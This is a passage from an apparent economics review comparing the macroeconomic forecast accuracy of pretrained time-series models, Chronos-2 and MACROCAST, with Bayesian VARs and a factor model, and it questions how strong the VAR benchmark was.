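The two-lag VARs only supply training examples, with fixed tightness settings of 0.05 or 0.10. The benchmark is a separate Bayesian VAR with six lags, constant volatility and tightness chosen by marginal likelihood. The test covers 123 series from August 1999 to December 2024 and scores forecasts against the data published about six months after the target month. It leaves out forecasts for January to June 2020. The figures are again median ratios of root mean squared errors to those of an AR(1):

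| Model | Current month | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 1.007 | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| Factor model | 0.977 | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.952 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| MACROCAST | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

The current month has no published data yet, so it corresponds to the one-month horizon in the earlier comparison.

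MACROCAST's gains are small but widespread. It was more accurate than the AR(1) for 86 per cent of the series one month ahead and about 75 per cent twelve months ahead, while the Bayesian VAR's share fell from 53 to 17 per cent. For payroll employment one month ahead, MACROCAST's ratio was 0.75 and the VAR's was 0.86. At the same horizon, the VAR was much better for unemployment (0.81 against 0.96) and slightly better for industrial production, but by three months ahead it was no longer better for industrial production.

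Housing again had the largest differences. Twelve months ahead, the median ratio was 0.76 for Chronos-2, 0.92 for MACROCAST and 1.03 for the Bayesian VAR. Contamination and greater size may each explain part of Chronos-2's lead over MACROCAST, but this test cannot separate their effects.

The same problem affects a study by Guerron-Quintana, Kumar and Liang (2026). According to a summary by Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, Chronos-2 was more accurate on average than Bayesian VARs for small, medium and large sets of variables, especially during crises. Crises are also when knowledge of later data would help most.

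### Was the Bayesian VAR a strong benchmark?

Both monthly comparisons used the data to set the tightness of the VAR's prior, an approach that earlier sections found to be sound. The August 2026 comparison also included a version with different shrinkage for a variable's own lags and the lags of other variables, and the results were broadly similar. The VAR benchmark could have been stronger in other respects.

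MACROCAST's median ratios were 2 to 5 per cent below the Bayesian VAR's, but neither VAR had stochastic volatility. Stochastic volatility reduced Clark's one-quarter-ahead errors by more than that for three of the four series. Adding it to the Bayesian VAR might bring a smaller gain here, but that could be enough to change the ranking.

The pandemic may also have worsened the VAR's forecasts in the MACROCAST test. The researchers left the worst months out of the scoring, but they don't describe adjusting the estimation for them. Nearly a fifth of the test period comes after June 2020, when a constant-volatility VAR would have given those extreme observations full weight. The AR(1) had the same problem, but the observations could distort only its two coefficients.

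The treatment of interest rates matters even more. In the August 2026 comparison, which kept the federal funds rate in levels, the Bayesian VAR had a ratio of 0.85 one month ahead. In the MACROCAST test, which differenced the rate, its ratio was 1.65 for the current month, the equivalent horizon. The two tests also used different dates and AR(1) benchmarks, but Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar attribute the poor result to differencing. They also kept the sum-of-coefficients prior, which suits data in levels. Applied to growth rates, this prior pulls each series towards a random walk in growth, although setting its tightness by marginal likelihood can weaken the pull.

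Six lags may be too few for prices, for which Marcellino and colleagues found large gains from using twelve. In the August 2026 comparison, the median ratio for prices twelve months ahead was 0.990 for the Bayesian VAR and 0.942 for Chronos. A small neural network that forecast each series from twelve of its own lags reached 0.964. It achieved about half of Chronos's advantage over the Bayesian VAR without pretraining, though its nonlinearity may have helped as well as its longer lags.

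The pandemic can't explain Chronos-2's lead over the Bayesian VAR from 1985 to 2019, but some of that lead may come from test data contaminating the model's training data. MACROCAST's training data is free of such contamination, but its lead is over a questionable benchmark. Both studies test statistical significance only against the AR(1), not against the Bayesian VAR. They also score only point forecasts, so they don't show how pretrained models compare with a VAR on density forecasts, where stochastic volatility helps most.
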